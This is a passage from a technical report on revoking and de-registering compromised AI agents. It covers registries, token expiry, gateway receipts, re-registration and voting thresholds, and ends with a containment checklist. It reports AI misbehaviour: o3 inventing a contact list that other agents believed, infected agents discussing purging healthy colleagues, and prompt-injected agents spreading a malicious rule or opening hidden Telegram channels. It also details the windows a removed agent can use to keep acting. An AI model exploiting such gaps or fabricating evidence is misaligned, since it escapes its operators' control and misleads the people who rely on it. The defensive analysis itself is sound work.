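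The agent has to renew its registration before it expires. At each renewal, the registration authority checks that the agent still meets the rules, then obtains a new certificate for it. If an owner forgets about an agent, its certificate expires without anybody having to revoke it.

Huang and colleagues also suggest testing agents between renewals. An agent that claims to judge the mood of a text would receive a text whose mood is already known, and a wrong reply could lead to more tests or to revocation. Like SentinelNet's scorer, this test can detect poor work but can't determine whether an agent is malicious.

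### Removal in ANS

The ANS life-cycle rules describe registration and renewal in four steps each, but removal in only one sentence. The registry deletes or flags the agent's entry, or the certificate authority revokes its certificate, for example because someone has stolen the private key.

Deleting one version of an agent from the registry can send callers to an older one. Suppose the registry lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the mail agent, and the firm wants to remove 1.1. In the published lookup procedure, a caller that accepts any version gets the highest one listed, and the service checks the certificate only after choosing a version. If the entry for 1.1 has been deleted, the caller gets 1.0, which may have the same fault. If the entry remains but its certificate has been revoked, the lookup chooses 1.1, fails the check and returns an error. The error is safer when the agent is malicious,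 so the administrator should either remove every version or leave the entries in place and revoke their certificates.

Callers may also keep an address they have already looked up. ANS recommends that they keep it for no more than five minutes before looking it up again.

### Revocation lists and live queries

Revoking a certificate doesn't change the certificate itself, so anyone relying on it needs another way to learn that it has been revoked. ANS allows two standard methods from the web and doesn't specify which to use.

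A certificate revocation list is a signed list of revoked certificates that the certificate authority publishes regularly. The calendar agent downloads the list and checks the mail agent's certificate against it. This works even when the authority is offline, and the authority doesn't learn which agents are talking to each other. However, the list can grow long, and it goes out of date. If the authority publishes once a day and the calendar agent downloads each list immediately, a revocation can go unnoticed for up to 24 hours.

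The other method is the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the calendar agent asks the authority about a single certificate when it needs the answer. The answer can be much fresher, but each query takes time and reveals to the authority who is contacting whom. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, stopped answering these queries in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons.

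Live queries also sometimes go unanswered, and the calendar agent needs a rule for that case. If it accepts the certificate anyway, an attacker who can block the query can keep using a revoked certificate, but if it rejects the certificate, an outage at the authority stops the office's work.

### Revocation and de-provisioning

Even when everyone learns of a revocation promptly, the agent may still have an identity and permissions (called entitlements) in the firm's systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements.

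If the administrator revokes the mail agent's token but leaves its account in place, the account still belongs to the group that may read customer files, and the invoicing system still lists it as a trusted sender. If somebody issues the account a new token, all of that access returns. South calls such an identity a dormant but persistent threat.

In a company, de-provisioning starts at the identity provider, the central service that handles logins. An administrator deletes the agent's identity there, which also invalidates its credentials. The identity provider then notifies every connected service, and each one removes the agent from its access lists. Someone also has to shut down or reassign anything the agent owned, such as a mailbox or a database.

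Companies already automate much of this for staff accounts with a standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). As of October 2025, the extension of SCIM to agents was an experimental draft. Another standard, the Shared Signals Framework, lets services notify each other of security events almost immediately, but only if both sides have adopted it.

South describes revocation as largely unsolved when agents delegate to each other. Some tokens let their holder make a more limited copy without contacting the issuer. The mail agent could give the calendar agent such a copy, and the calendar agent could pass on a narrower one. If the firm then revokes the mail agent's access, it has no clear way to cancel the copies at once. South therefore recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows, to limit the damage if revocation comes late.

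### Four states, and a record that stays

A registry that lists agents only as present or absent can't distinguish an agent under investigation from one that has been permanently removed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 literature review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, uses four states: registered, active, suspended and retired.

In the office, the mail agent would be registered once the firm had recorded its owner, purpose and permitted tools, and active once it was working with valid credentials. The administrator would suspend it on Monday afternoon, and after the investigation it would either return to active or be retired. Surapani and colleagues list leaked credentials, poisoned memory and detected prompt injection among the reasons for revocation, along with ordinary events such as a finished task or a change of model. An agent that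 gains a new tool should also need fresh approval, because it can now do more than anyone agreed to.

An agent's record remains after the agent is retired. Surapani and colleagues want to keep revocation separate from deletion so that the audit trail survives and nobody can later deny what the agent did or who authorised it. If the firm discovers in March that customer files leaked in January, it needs to know which agent had access then. Keeping the record can also prevent a new agent from taking the retired agent's name. FIPA's registries allowed such reuse.

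This is compatible with South's white paper, which calls for both purging the identity from every system and keeping audit logs of everything agents do. A firm can do both by deleting the agent's permissions and keeping its history.

None of these steps work for an agent that was never registered, which Surapani and colleagues call a shadow agent. An employee might connect one to the company's mail with a personal password, and the logs would then show only the employee. They warn that burdensome registration rules encourage shadow agents, so registering an agent has to be easy.

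### Orderly retirement and emergency removal

The order of the steps should depend on why the agent is leaving. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a design for Amazon's AgentCore platform, begins retirement with a grace period. The operator then moves traffic away from the agent, marks it as retired in the registry, and finally shuts down its program.

A grace period suits an agent that is only out of date, because its users have time to switch and no job stops halfway. It would be a mistake for the office's mail agent, which could keep sending customer files until the period ended. In an emergency, operators can stop the agent first and update the registry afterward.

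*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design, requires revocation to stop new delegated work and to define what happens to operations in progress. For example, if the invoice agent is halfway through a payment run, somebody has to decide whether to let it finish. The design also requires a terminated agent to leave a record of its final state.

### SAGA: removal by refusing new keys

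Instead of announcing every revocation, a system can give agents permissions that expire quickly. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a system in *SAGA*. A central service, the Provider, holds the registry and enforces each owner's rules about which agents may contact theirs (see also the follow-up paper, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, 2026).

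Before the mail agent can write to the calendar agent, it must ask the Provider for permission. If the calendar agent's rules allow the contact, the Provider gives the mail agent a one-time key, which the two agents use to derive a shared secret. The calendar agent then issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, $Q_{\max}$. The mail agent attaches this token to each message it sends to the calendar agent. The Provider does not see these messages. When the token runs out, the mail agent has to ask the Provider again.

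Only the mail agent's owner can remove it, by deactivating it at the Provider. The calendar agent's owner can still block the mail agent by changing the calendar agent's contact rules. Copies of an agent share its keys and identity, so they gain no extra permissions and should lose the ability to open new contacts when the original does.

Unless the system makes receiving agents check with the Provider, a deactivated agent can keep using tokens it already holds until they expire or reach their limit. Syros and colleagues write that a token stops working when its holder is deactivated, but the checks they list for the receiving agent are that the token belongs to the sender, hasn't expired and is within its limit. None of these involves asking the Provider.

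A low limit reduces this risk but makes agents contact the Provider more often. For $m$ requests, the added time is

$$(\text{RTT} + t_{\text{crypto}})\left\lceil \frac{m}{Q_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

where RTT is the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, and $t_{\text{crypto}}$ is the time for the cryptography, which Syros and colleagues measured at 7 milliseconds. The table assumes a round trip of 150 milliseconds and 100 requests.

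| Requests per token | Trips to the Provider | Added time | Most requests left on one token after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 s | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 s | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.3 s | 50 |

If each token allows 10 messages and the mail agent has fresh tokens for all five colleagues, it could send up to 50 more messages. Ten messages to one colleague could be enough for one of AgentWorm's eight-turn attempts.

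With a limit of 10, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to the measured tasks, which included scheduling a meeting and filing an expense report. That was less than 0.6% of the total time, because the language models took far longer. Syros and colleagues published timings for registration, first contact and tokens, but not for deactivation.

They also tried eight attacks. The system rejected seven, including the use of another agent's token and an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token and could communicate until the token ran out. Syros and colleagues argue that these limits would prevent a widespread outbreak, but none of the eight attacks involved one agent infecting another.

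### OpenAgenet: sending out a change of status

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that splits registration and discovery among several services, so notice of a removal has to pass through more steps. A registrar accepts an agent's registration, a central platform called Root verifies and publishes it, and a distribution service passes it to discovery nodes, which answer searches. After a removal, the discovery nodes have to update their indexes and stop returning the agent as a valid result.

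According to Xu, an operator can separately withdraw one version of an agent, the agent's whole identity, a single credential, or the address where it can be reached. Revoking a credential doesn't delete the identity, and taking an address offline doesn't revoke the credential or the identity. Historical records stay available for audit but are marked as no longer valid.

Under the design, a node also must not keep treating an old "active" status as current if it has fallen behind, has missed an update or can't reach the source. It should suspend sensitive actions or report the status as unknown. It may still show an old copy of the directory if it labels the copy as old.

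OpenAgenet keeps something close to a transparency log for the services that run the network. This is a public record that operators can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. Each change in a service's permissions goes onto a blockchain with a sequence number and a digest, a short code computed from the entry's contents. Each entry also includes the previous entry's digest, so a missing or altered entry breaks the chain. A log like this lets outsiders see when a removal happened.

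The log shows that on 4 June 2026 the operators revoked three old registrars and two old discovery nodes within about ten minutes. Later that morning, they suspended five other nodes and restored each about half a minute later, which looks like a test of the mechanism. All ten were infrastructure services, not agents.

Revoking a registrar doesn't remove the agents it has registered. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) specifies that Root should reject a revoked registrar's future submissions, and Xu notes that resources already published are not automatically revoked. If a registrar had knowingly admitted malicious agents, somebody would still have to review each of them.

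Xu reports a local test in which 5,000 new entries took about 16 seconds to reach Root and the distribution service, and about 24 seconds to reach the single discovery node. The test timed only publication, so a revocation might take more or less time.

### What exists and what is only specified

| Design | Who holds the list | How others learn of a removal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A registry, with a certificate authority | New lookups, revocation lists or live queries | Specification |
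| SCIM extension for agents | The firm's identity provider | A deletion notice to connected services | Experimental draft in October 2025 |
| SAGA | The Provider | It refuses new keys, and old tokens run out | Built and measured, but deactivation not timed |
| OpenAgenet | Root, with service permissions on a blockchain | Status updates sent from service to service | Built; publication timed, but not removal |

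SAGA has the strongest evidence for controlling who can start a conversation. None of these designs comes with a measurement of the delay between an administrator's decision to remove an agent and the last message another agent accepts from it. The removal rate in the epidemic models depends on that delay.

### What A2A and MCP provide

Two widely used protocols for communication between agents leave most of de-registration to other systems. With Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a description of itself and others contact it directly. Syros and colleagues noted in 2025 that A2A had no central registry and no way to set rules about who may contact a particular agent. An owner can take down the description and shut off the server, but A2A itself doesn't notify agents that saved the address. The 2025 versions of A2A let a caller cancel a task, but the agent remains available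 for other tasks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its first version had no authentication, but its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, a common standard for granting limited access through tokens. The November 2025 specification recommends short-lived tokens and lets a server end a session. Neither protocol's 2025 versions defined a procedure for de-registering an agent everywhere.

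MCP's dynamic client registration could make removal easier to undo. It lets any program register with a server and receive credentials, so if an administrator blocked a malicious agent, the agent's operator could register it again under a new identity. South criticises the feature because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person.

### A real removal: Salesloft Drift

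Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to customers. Many had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, which it accessed with OAuth tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

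On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for Drift, which cut off access for existing customers. The revoked tokens included refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens, so the attacker could not request replacements. Salesforce also withdrew Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for add-ons, which prevented new installations.

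On 28 August, Google said that the attacker had accessed Google Workspace as well as Salesforce, using tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the integration and advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift itself offline in early September.

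The attacker used stolen tokens, and no agent infected another. The attacker didn't need to manipulate Drift, so cleaning its instructions or memory would not have helped. Mass revocation worked because Salesforce could identify every token issued to one application, but it also cut off legitimate customers' connections. Revocation could not recover the copied records, which the attacker had searched for passwords and keys to other services.

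## What keeps running after de-registration

The attacker who stole Drift's tokens had twelve days to use them before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them. Even when removal is faster, a de-registered agent can use its tokens until they expire, and jobs it has started can finish without it. Other agents may keep its address, its instructions or the skills it recommended. Its operator may register it again under another name.

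### Counting the minutes

Receivers can check some tokens by themselves, from the signature and expiry time, without contacting the service that issued them. With such tokens, the longest time a harmful agent can keep sending messages is

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{token}},$$

that is, the time to detect the agent, to decide on its removal, for notice of the removal to reach the token service, and for the last token to expire.

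Suppose the mail agent first sends its rule at 10:02 on Monday and an alarm goes off two hours later. The administrator checks the logs for half an hour and then de-registers the agent. The firm's token service refreshes its copy of the registry every five minutes and issues tokens that last an hour. In the worst case, the service renews the agent's token just before the first refresh after de-registration. If the agent sends one message a minute, the message count is as follows.

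| Delay | Ends at | Messages sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12:02 | 120 |
| Decision | 12:32 | 30 |
| Notice reaches the token service | 12:37 | 5 |
| Last token expires | 13:37 | 60 |
| Total | | 215 |

The agent sends 65 of these messages after its removal, enough for eight AgentWorm attempts of eight turns each. If it renewed its token only when the old one expired, it would have about 32 minutes left on average after removal. An attacker who can renew early will always have nearly the full hour.

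Five-minute tokens would lower the total from 215 messages to 160. Detecting the agent in 30 minutes would lower it to 125, so the firm would gain more from faster detection than from tokens that expire sooner. These totals apply only if the other agents check just the token. If the calendar agent looked up every sender in the registry every five minutes, it would stop accepting the malicious agent's messages by 12:37, regardless of when the token expired.

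The alternative to a locally checked token is one that works like a reference number. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that the receiver must then ask the issuer about the token each time, much as with live certificate queries, so the issuer can revoke it immediately.

Microsoft's login service issues one-hour tokens by default. The company tried shorter ones but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now also notifies some of its services directly of events such as the deletion of a staff account. These notices usually take effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens in sessions that use them last up to 28 hours, so a service that missed a notice could presumably accept a revoked token for much longer than before. Changes to group membership can take a day to spread, so an administrator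 who removes an account from a group should also revoke its sessions.

Automation can shorten the first two delays. In a test reported in *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway handed out fake credentials and revoked any agent that used one. Three attacking agents lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the gateway gave them the fake credentials. It refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another run, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent that had the correct key but chose the fake one.

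### Jobs that outlive the agent

An agent listed as "offline" in a directory may still be running. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, an agent sends a "deregister" message when it shuts down. The server then marks it as offline and stops checking whether it is running. If a compromised agent sent that message and kept running, these checks would no longer detect it.

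Stopping the program may not stop its current action either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In every one, at least one type of tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, often because the tool ran on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. In all five frameworks that can pause for human approval of an action, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause.

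There is usually only one late action of this kind, which was already in progress, but it could be a payment. Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. In the tests, the gate blocked all the late actions and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can't block an action that takes another route.

Jobs that an outside service has accepted are harder to stop. For example, the mail agent might schedule a midnight upload of customer files with a file-transfer company. On Monday evening the administrator cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees its program exit. The transfer company still carries out the upload at midnight, because it accepted the job while the token was valid and has no reason to check the token again.

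*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for work that continues after an agent is de-registered. The operator first withdraws the agent's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then refuses further actions that depend on that authority, and the operator accounts for every job still in transit between services. In a small test, a scheduled job still took effect in all three runs that used only cancellation or only the withdrawal of authority. It did not take effect in either of the two runs where the service also refused work under the old authority.

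The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause any actions, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. If the transfer company offers no way to query or block a job, the administrator can't reach the first verdict, even if the network appears inactive.

### Sub-agents and borrowed permissions

Some agents start other agents and hand them part of a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that these sub-agents can keep running unseen after their parent stops. It recommends that a parent pass on the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, that every sub-agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. The time limit and the cap still work if a malicious parent withholds the signal or a parent crashes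 and can't send it.

A sub-agent's permissions can also depend on its parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat" credentials, which a sub-agent can use only while it receives regular proof that its parent is live. If each proof lasted 30 seconds, an orphaned sub-agent would lose its access within about 30 seconds of the last one. But an ordinary crash of the parent would also cut off healthy sub-agents.

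Cascading revocation, which withdraws everything that descends from a removed agent, causes trouble when an agent has more than one parent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Removing the scheduling agent and everything below it would also stop the billing work. But if the operator leaves the task agent running, it may continue jobs that only the scheduling agent had authorised. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only after the operator explicitly moves its work to the billing agent's authority and confirms that this authority is sufficient.

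Revoking a refresh token doesn't always end the access tokens obtained with it. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that it should also end the access tokens from the same grant, if the server supports that. When an access token is revoked, the server may choose whether to end the refresh token too, so an administrator who revokes only the mail agent's access token may leave the agent able to request another. The server also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just revoked, so a mistyped token can appear to have been revoked.

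### When a revocation is complete

A success code shows only that one server has processed a request. Many systems put gateways between agents and their tools, and each gateway may keep its own copy of an agent's permissions. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path from the issuer to the tool into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
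| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set observation period |

For a revoked permission $e$, an observation period $W$ and the list of gateways $G(e)$ that might accept the permission, the revocation is complete only if

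$$C0(e) \ \land \bigwedge_{g \in G(e)} \big[\, C4(g,e) \land C5(g,e,W) \,\big],$$

which means that the issuer has recorded it and every gateway on the list meets the last two conditions.

Progress up to C3 doesn't show whether the block is complete. Two networks could have identical records from C0 to C3, even though every gateway installs the block in one, while in the other the link between a receiver and one of its gateways is down and that gateway lets a forbidden call through. Anyone who sees only the records has to give the same answer for both networks, and "complete" would be wrong for the second.

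Liu and colleagues set up this situation on 16 rented servers. Two receivers each passed notices to four gateways. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers ended a session on Keycloak, an open-source login server, and then attempted 225 calls that would each create a file or a database row. The gateways refused every call. The researchers then cut only the links from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, but its gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls in every round, and each of those calls created its file or row. Once the researchers restored the links, the gateways refused every call again. A second set of 16 servers produced the same counts.

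The 49.8% failure rate follows from the experiment's design, because the four disconnected gateways handled 112 of the calls. It does not measure how often revocation fails in practice, but the experiment shows that a system can report a notice as delivered and stored while half its gateways do not act on it.

The team also tested a live agent on the older model GPT-4.1 mini and revoked its access after its first tool call. With the block installed, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the gateways lacked the block, it made 344 calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or a database. These figures measure only what the agent could still do after revocation, as it rarely completed its tasks correctly.

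Receipts from every gateway are better evidence than a stored notice, but they don't undo calls that went through before the block. Liu and colleagues compared rules for declaring completion on eight constructed cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly accepted the other seven, and one that stopped at C4 wrongly accepted five. The full rule made no mistakes, but its result covers only the listed gateways and the chosen period. The experiments tested tool calls, not messages between agents.

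They also simulated several ways to deliver notices to 1,000 gateways when an operator suppressed 20% of the direct notices. With direct notices and a separate repair path, gateways let through about 0.9 outdated calls each, compared with 51 when they read a central log every ten seconds. But the repair path exceeded the researchers' message budget when half the notices went missing. Checking every call with the issuer, and refusing the call when the issuer didn't answer, blocked a fifth of legitimate use.

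In the OpenAgenet design, Xu also wants every status check to return the source of the status and when it was last observed. A calendar agent that learned the mail agent was "active, as of Sunday" could then check again before acting.

### Colleagues that keep the address

After de-registration, the mail agent and the calendar agent still have each other's addresses and can write to each other. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) note in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that agents using the Agent Communication Protocol can find one another through fixed files as well as a registry, even offline. If the firm copied such a file to six computers, it has to correct all six copies.

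Shutting down the mail agent's address stops messages to it, but the agent can still send them. Either the network has to block those messages, or other agents have to check the sender's current status before acting on them. Customers still need the agent's public email address to work, so the replacement mail agent will inherit it and may receive the attacker's next email.

An agent may also have channels the administrator doesn't know about. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection added a chat connection to an OpenClaw agent. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. Removing such an agent from the office's registry and message system would leave the Telegram channel open. If the network enforced a list of permitted outside connections, it would block the channel even if nobody had discovered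 it. The laboratory worm of June 2026 is a more extreme case because its copies never appear in a registry.

### Files that keep the influence

The rule can outlast the mail agent in any other agent that saved it, or in a file that looks harmless. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

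Nobody had attacked the group, and the file contained no instructions. The operators banned o3 after months of repeated fabrications. Banning it as soon as the file appeared would have removed the agent that invented the list, but the other agents could still have found the file. A label recording who created the file, and from what evidence, might have helped them recognise that it was worthless.

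Suppose the office's records agent summarises the common folder every week, and the summary includes the mail agent's rule. Deleting the original note can still leave the summary, a copy in the search index and a plan that the purchasing agent made from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists all of these as things an operator should check, along with skills, permissions and anything sent outside. It advises quarantining the material and recording where each item came from before deleting anything.

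The search should therefore follow the records of which agent read or wrote each item, not the wording of the rule. Someone also has to remove any harmful skill from every agent that installed it. The administrator should then restart each cleaned agent and give it ordinary work to see whether the rule reappears.

### Return under a new name

Removing an identity achieves little if its owner can easily get another. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, one party can always pose as many in a network unless a central authority vouches for identities. A malicious agent can use extra identities to return after being removed, or to recommend itself to others, as the three agents with official-sounding names did on Microsoft's platform.

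Registering many agents is already easy. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of about 88 agents per owner. One person may have good reasons to run several agents, but a reputation system that counted each owner's agents as independent witnesses would be easy to manipulate.

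*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, argues that if people can change names freely, someone with a bad record can always come back as a newcomer. Established members therefore have to treat every newcomer with some distrust, including honest ones. The same problem arises on an open registry, where a de-registered agent can return under a new name.

An entry fee makes each new identity cost something. Let an identity earn the attacker $v$ per hour, and let $T$ be the hours it lasts before removal. For an attacker who wants money, a fee $F$ makes returning unprofitable only if

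$$F > vT.$$

At $10 an hour and the 215 minutes in the office example, the fee would have to exceed about $36. If operators removed the agent after 30 minutes, $5 would be enough. Faster removal therefore also lowers the fee for honest newcomers. But a modest fee won't deter an attacker who expects to steal valuable files or just wants to cause damage, and it might keep out a student with a useful agent.

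Probation makes newcomers wait instead of charging them a fee. A platform might limit how many messages a new agent can send and block its access to sensitive data for the first 30 days. This limits the damage a de-registered agent can do if it quickly re-registers, but honest newcomers also lose a month of full use. An attacker can also register 100 agents on the same day and have them all finish probation together, whereas 100 entry fees would cost 100 times as much as one.

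Registries can instead tie each agent to a verified owner and apply a ban to the owner. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. Identity checks usually rely on official documents, phone numbers or payment cards, and they are hard to do at scale. They also require newcomers to give up some privacy and exclude people who lack the right documents. South describes a lighter proposal that puts an agent's details at a web address servers can check, though an attacker could still buy another address for a few dollars.

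Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise between anonymity and verification. An intermediary would give each person one pseudonym that they could never replace, without revealing who they were. Honest newcomers could then join without paying a fee or publishing their names, but everyone would have to trust the intermediary to issue only one pseudonym per person.

Verification doesn't help if an honest owner restores an infected backup, so a registry also needs a rule for agents that return. Xu treats lifting a suspension and issuing a new credential after a revocation as separate operations, and lets each network decide whether to allow the second. A sensible policy would require evidence that the fault is gone, because re-entry can prolong an outbreak even without a malicious owner.

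### A containment checklist

The administrator can call the mail agent contained only after confirming every item below. As in Zhu and Wang's procedure, if evidence for any item is missing, containment remains undetermined.

1. The agent's program, scheduled jobs and sub-agents have stopped, according to the machines that ran them and not just the registry.
2. All its access tokens and refresh tokens, including copies it passed to others, have expired or no longer work.
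3. Every gateway has confirmed the block, and a harmless test request with the old credential fails at each one.
4. Outside services have cancelled or accounted for every job they accepted from the agent.
5. Colleagues reject its messages, including those sent to a saved address, and the network blocks any outside channel the firm hasn't approved.
6. Every agent that received its messages or read its files has passed an inspection, a restart and a trial on ordinary work.
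7. Nobody can load the notes, summaries, search entries, plans and skills that came from it, and the firm has kept copies as evidence.
8. The email, web page, add-on or supplier through which the trouble arrived can't start it again.
9. The registry has kept the agent's record, and its name, keys and owner can't return without a review.
10. The rule hasn't reappeared during an observation period that covers the office's slowest routine, such as the month-end invoice run.

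## Who may remove an agent, and what happens when they are wrong

The containment checklist works only if the administrator has the authority to carry it out. In an office with one owner, the administrator has that authority. On a platform where thousands of people run agents, or among firms whose agents trade with each other, someone has to hold the power to remove an agent, and whoever holds it can be slow, mistaken or dishonest. That power could belong to one registry operator, several operators who must agree, or the agents themselves, which can vote a peer out or ignore it.

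### One operator, several operators or the agents

A single registry operator can act as soon as it has enough evidence, and one change to the registry reaches everyone who consults it. But nobody can remove an agent while the operator is offline, and an attacker who takes over the operator can delist honest agents and protect malicious ones.

Suppose there are three operators and any two can remove an agent. An attacker then has to control two of them to expel an honest agent or to block the removal of a malicious one. Removal can still be fast. If each operator independently answers within an hour 90% of the time, at least two will do so 97% of the time. If all three had to agree, the figure would drop to 73%. However, operators often don't fail independently. Three operators that rely on the same detector will tend to make the same mistake about the same agent.

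| Who decides | Speed | What can block a removal | What an attacker needs to expel an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | One review | One operator offline or under the attacker's control | Control of the operator, or false evidence that convinces it |
| Two of three operators | The second answer to arrive | Two operators offline or under the attacker's control | Control of two, or false evidence that convinces two |
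| Agents, by vote | Fast if enough of them notice the problem | Too few honest voters | Enough colluding or fake voters |
| Each agent for itself | Immediate, but only for that agent | Nothing, though others may keep listening | False evidence that convinces the agents one by one |

### When a registrar or the root is compromised

OpenAgenet gives its registrars, the services that accept registrations, little power to deceive the rest of the network. Xu requires the central Root platform to repeat a registrar's checks instead of trusting the results. Root verifies that the registrar has authority to submit the entry, that the agent's owner signed it, and that nobody has altered the files. A compromised registrar therefore can't publish a false update for an agent whose key it doesn't hold. It can still admit a malicious agent whose owner signs everything correctly, because a signature proves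 only that the owner controls the agent.

A compromised Root would be much worse. Xu warns that it could alter entries awaiting publication, forge its own proofs of publication and stop entries from spreading. Stopping an honest agent's entry from spreading would in effect de-register the agent without anyone having decided to remove it.

The design limits the damage by keeping some powers away from Root. Owners hold their own private keys, and the blockchain records which services have authority to run the network. Xu wants Root's signing keys and databases isolated and accessible to as few people as possible. After an attack, the operators would check the backups and resynchronise the other services, without touching the owners' keys or the blockchain record. The network depends on one Root for now because the method for coordinating several still needs development.

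### Voting a car off the network

Engineers faced a similar problem almost twenty years ago, when they designed networks of cars that warn each other by radio about accidents and sudden braking. A driver could tamper with a car so that it reported a crash that never happened, perhaps to clear the road ahead. The car would hold a valid certificate, which the licensing authority could revoke. But Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues pointed out in *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks* (2007) that cars are not always in contact with the authority, so a revocation might reach them too late.

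A central authority may also be unable to tell who is lying. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of one sensor accusing another of giving inconsistent locations. If the other denies it, the base station can determine only that one of the two is misbehaving. A registry operator would have the same problem if the calendar agent complained about the mail agent and neither owner had kept logs.

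*Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) describes LEAVE, a protocol by Raya and colleagues that lets nearby cars vote to exclude a suspect. A car that detects false messages broadcasts a warning. Each car in range adds up the warnings against the suspect, giving less weight to accusers that have been accused themselves, and blacklists the suspect if the total exceeds half the number of cars nearby. The accusers then broadcast an instruction to disregard the suspect, with four supporting signatures, and cars that did not witness the misbehavior obey it. The exclusion is local and lasts only until the authority can decide whether to revoke the suspect's certificate.

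Requiring only four signatures makes the scheme fast but also vulnerable. In heavy traffic with 40 cars in range, four is a tenth of them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more devices than the threshold could eject any honest car. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) reports the criticism that an honest local majority is less likely than the designers of such schemes assumed.

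The attacker may not need several cars, because cars in these networks often use changing pseudonyms to protect their drivers' privacy. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) notes that one attacker can use several pseudonyms at once to create a majority. AI agents are vulnerable to the same trick, as the three impostors showed by vouching for each other on Microsoft's platform. The same survey describes a partial safeguard, which is to consider how far each accuser is trusted before making a removal permanent.

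### How many colluders can expel an honest agent

Suppose the six office agents may remove a colleague if $t$ of them vote for it, and the accused has no vote. In a group of $n$ agents, $m$ are malicious or infected and vote together. They can expel an honest agent if $m \ge t$. The honest agents can remove one of the colluders if $n - m \ge t$, provided that all of them have noticed the problem. The rule therefore protects honest agents and still removes harmful ones only if

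$$m < t \le n - m .$$

No threshold can satisfy this unless honest agents are in the majority. For six agents, the numbers are as follows.

| Votes needed for removal | Colluders needed to expel an honest agent | Colluders needed to protect one of their own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

The two numbers in each row add up to seven, so requiring another vote to expel an agent makes false expulsions harder but also makes malicious agents easier to protect.

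By Monday afternoon, three of the office's agents hold the malicious rule. If removal takes three votes, whichever side calls the first vote wins. The infected mail, calendar and invoice agents can expel the support, records and purchasing agents one by one, or the healthy agents can do the same to them. With a threshold of four, neither side can remove anyone. The infected side might well move first, since infected agents in the mind virus experiments discussed purging their healthy colleagues.

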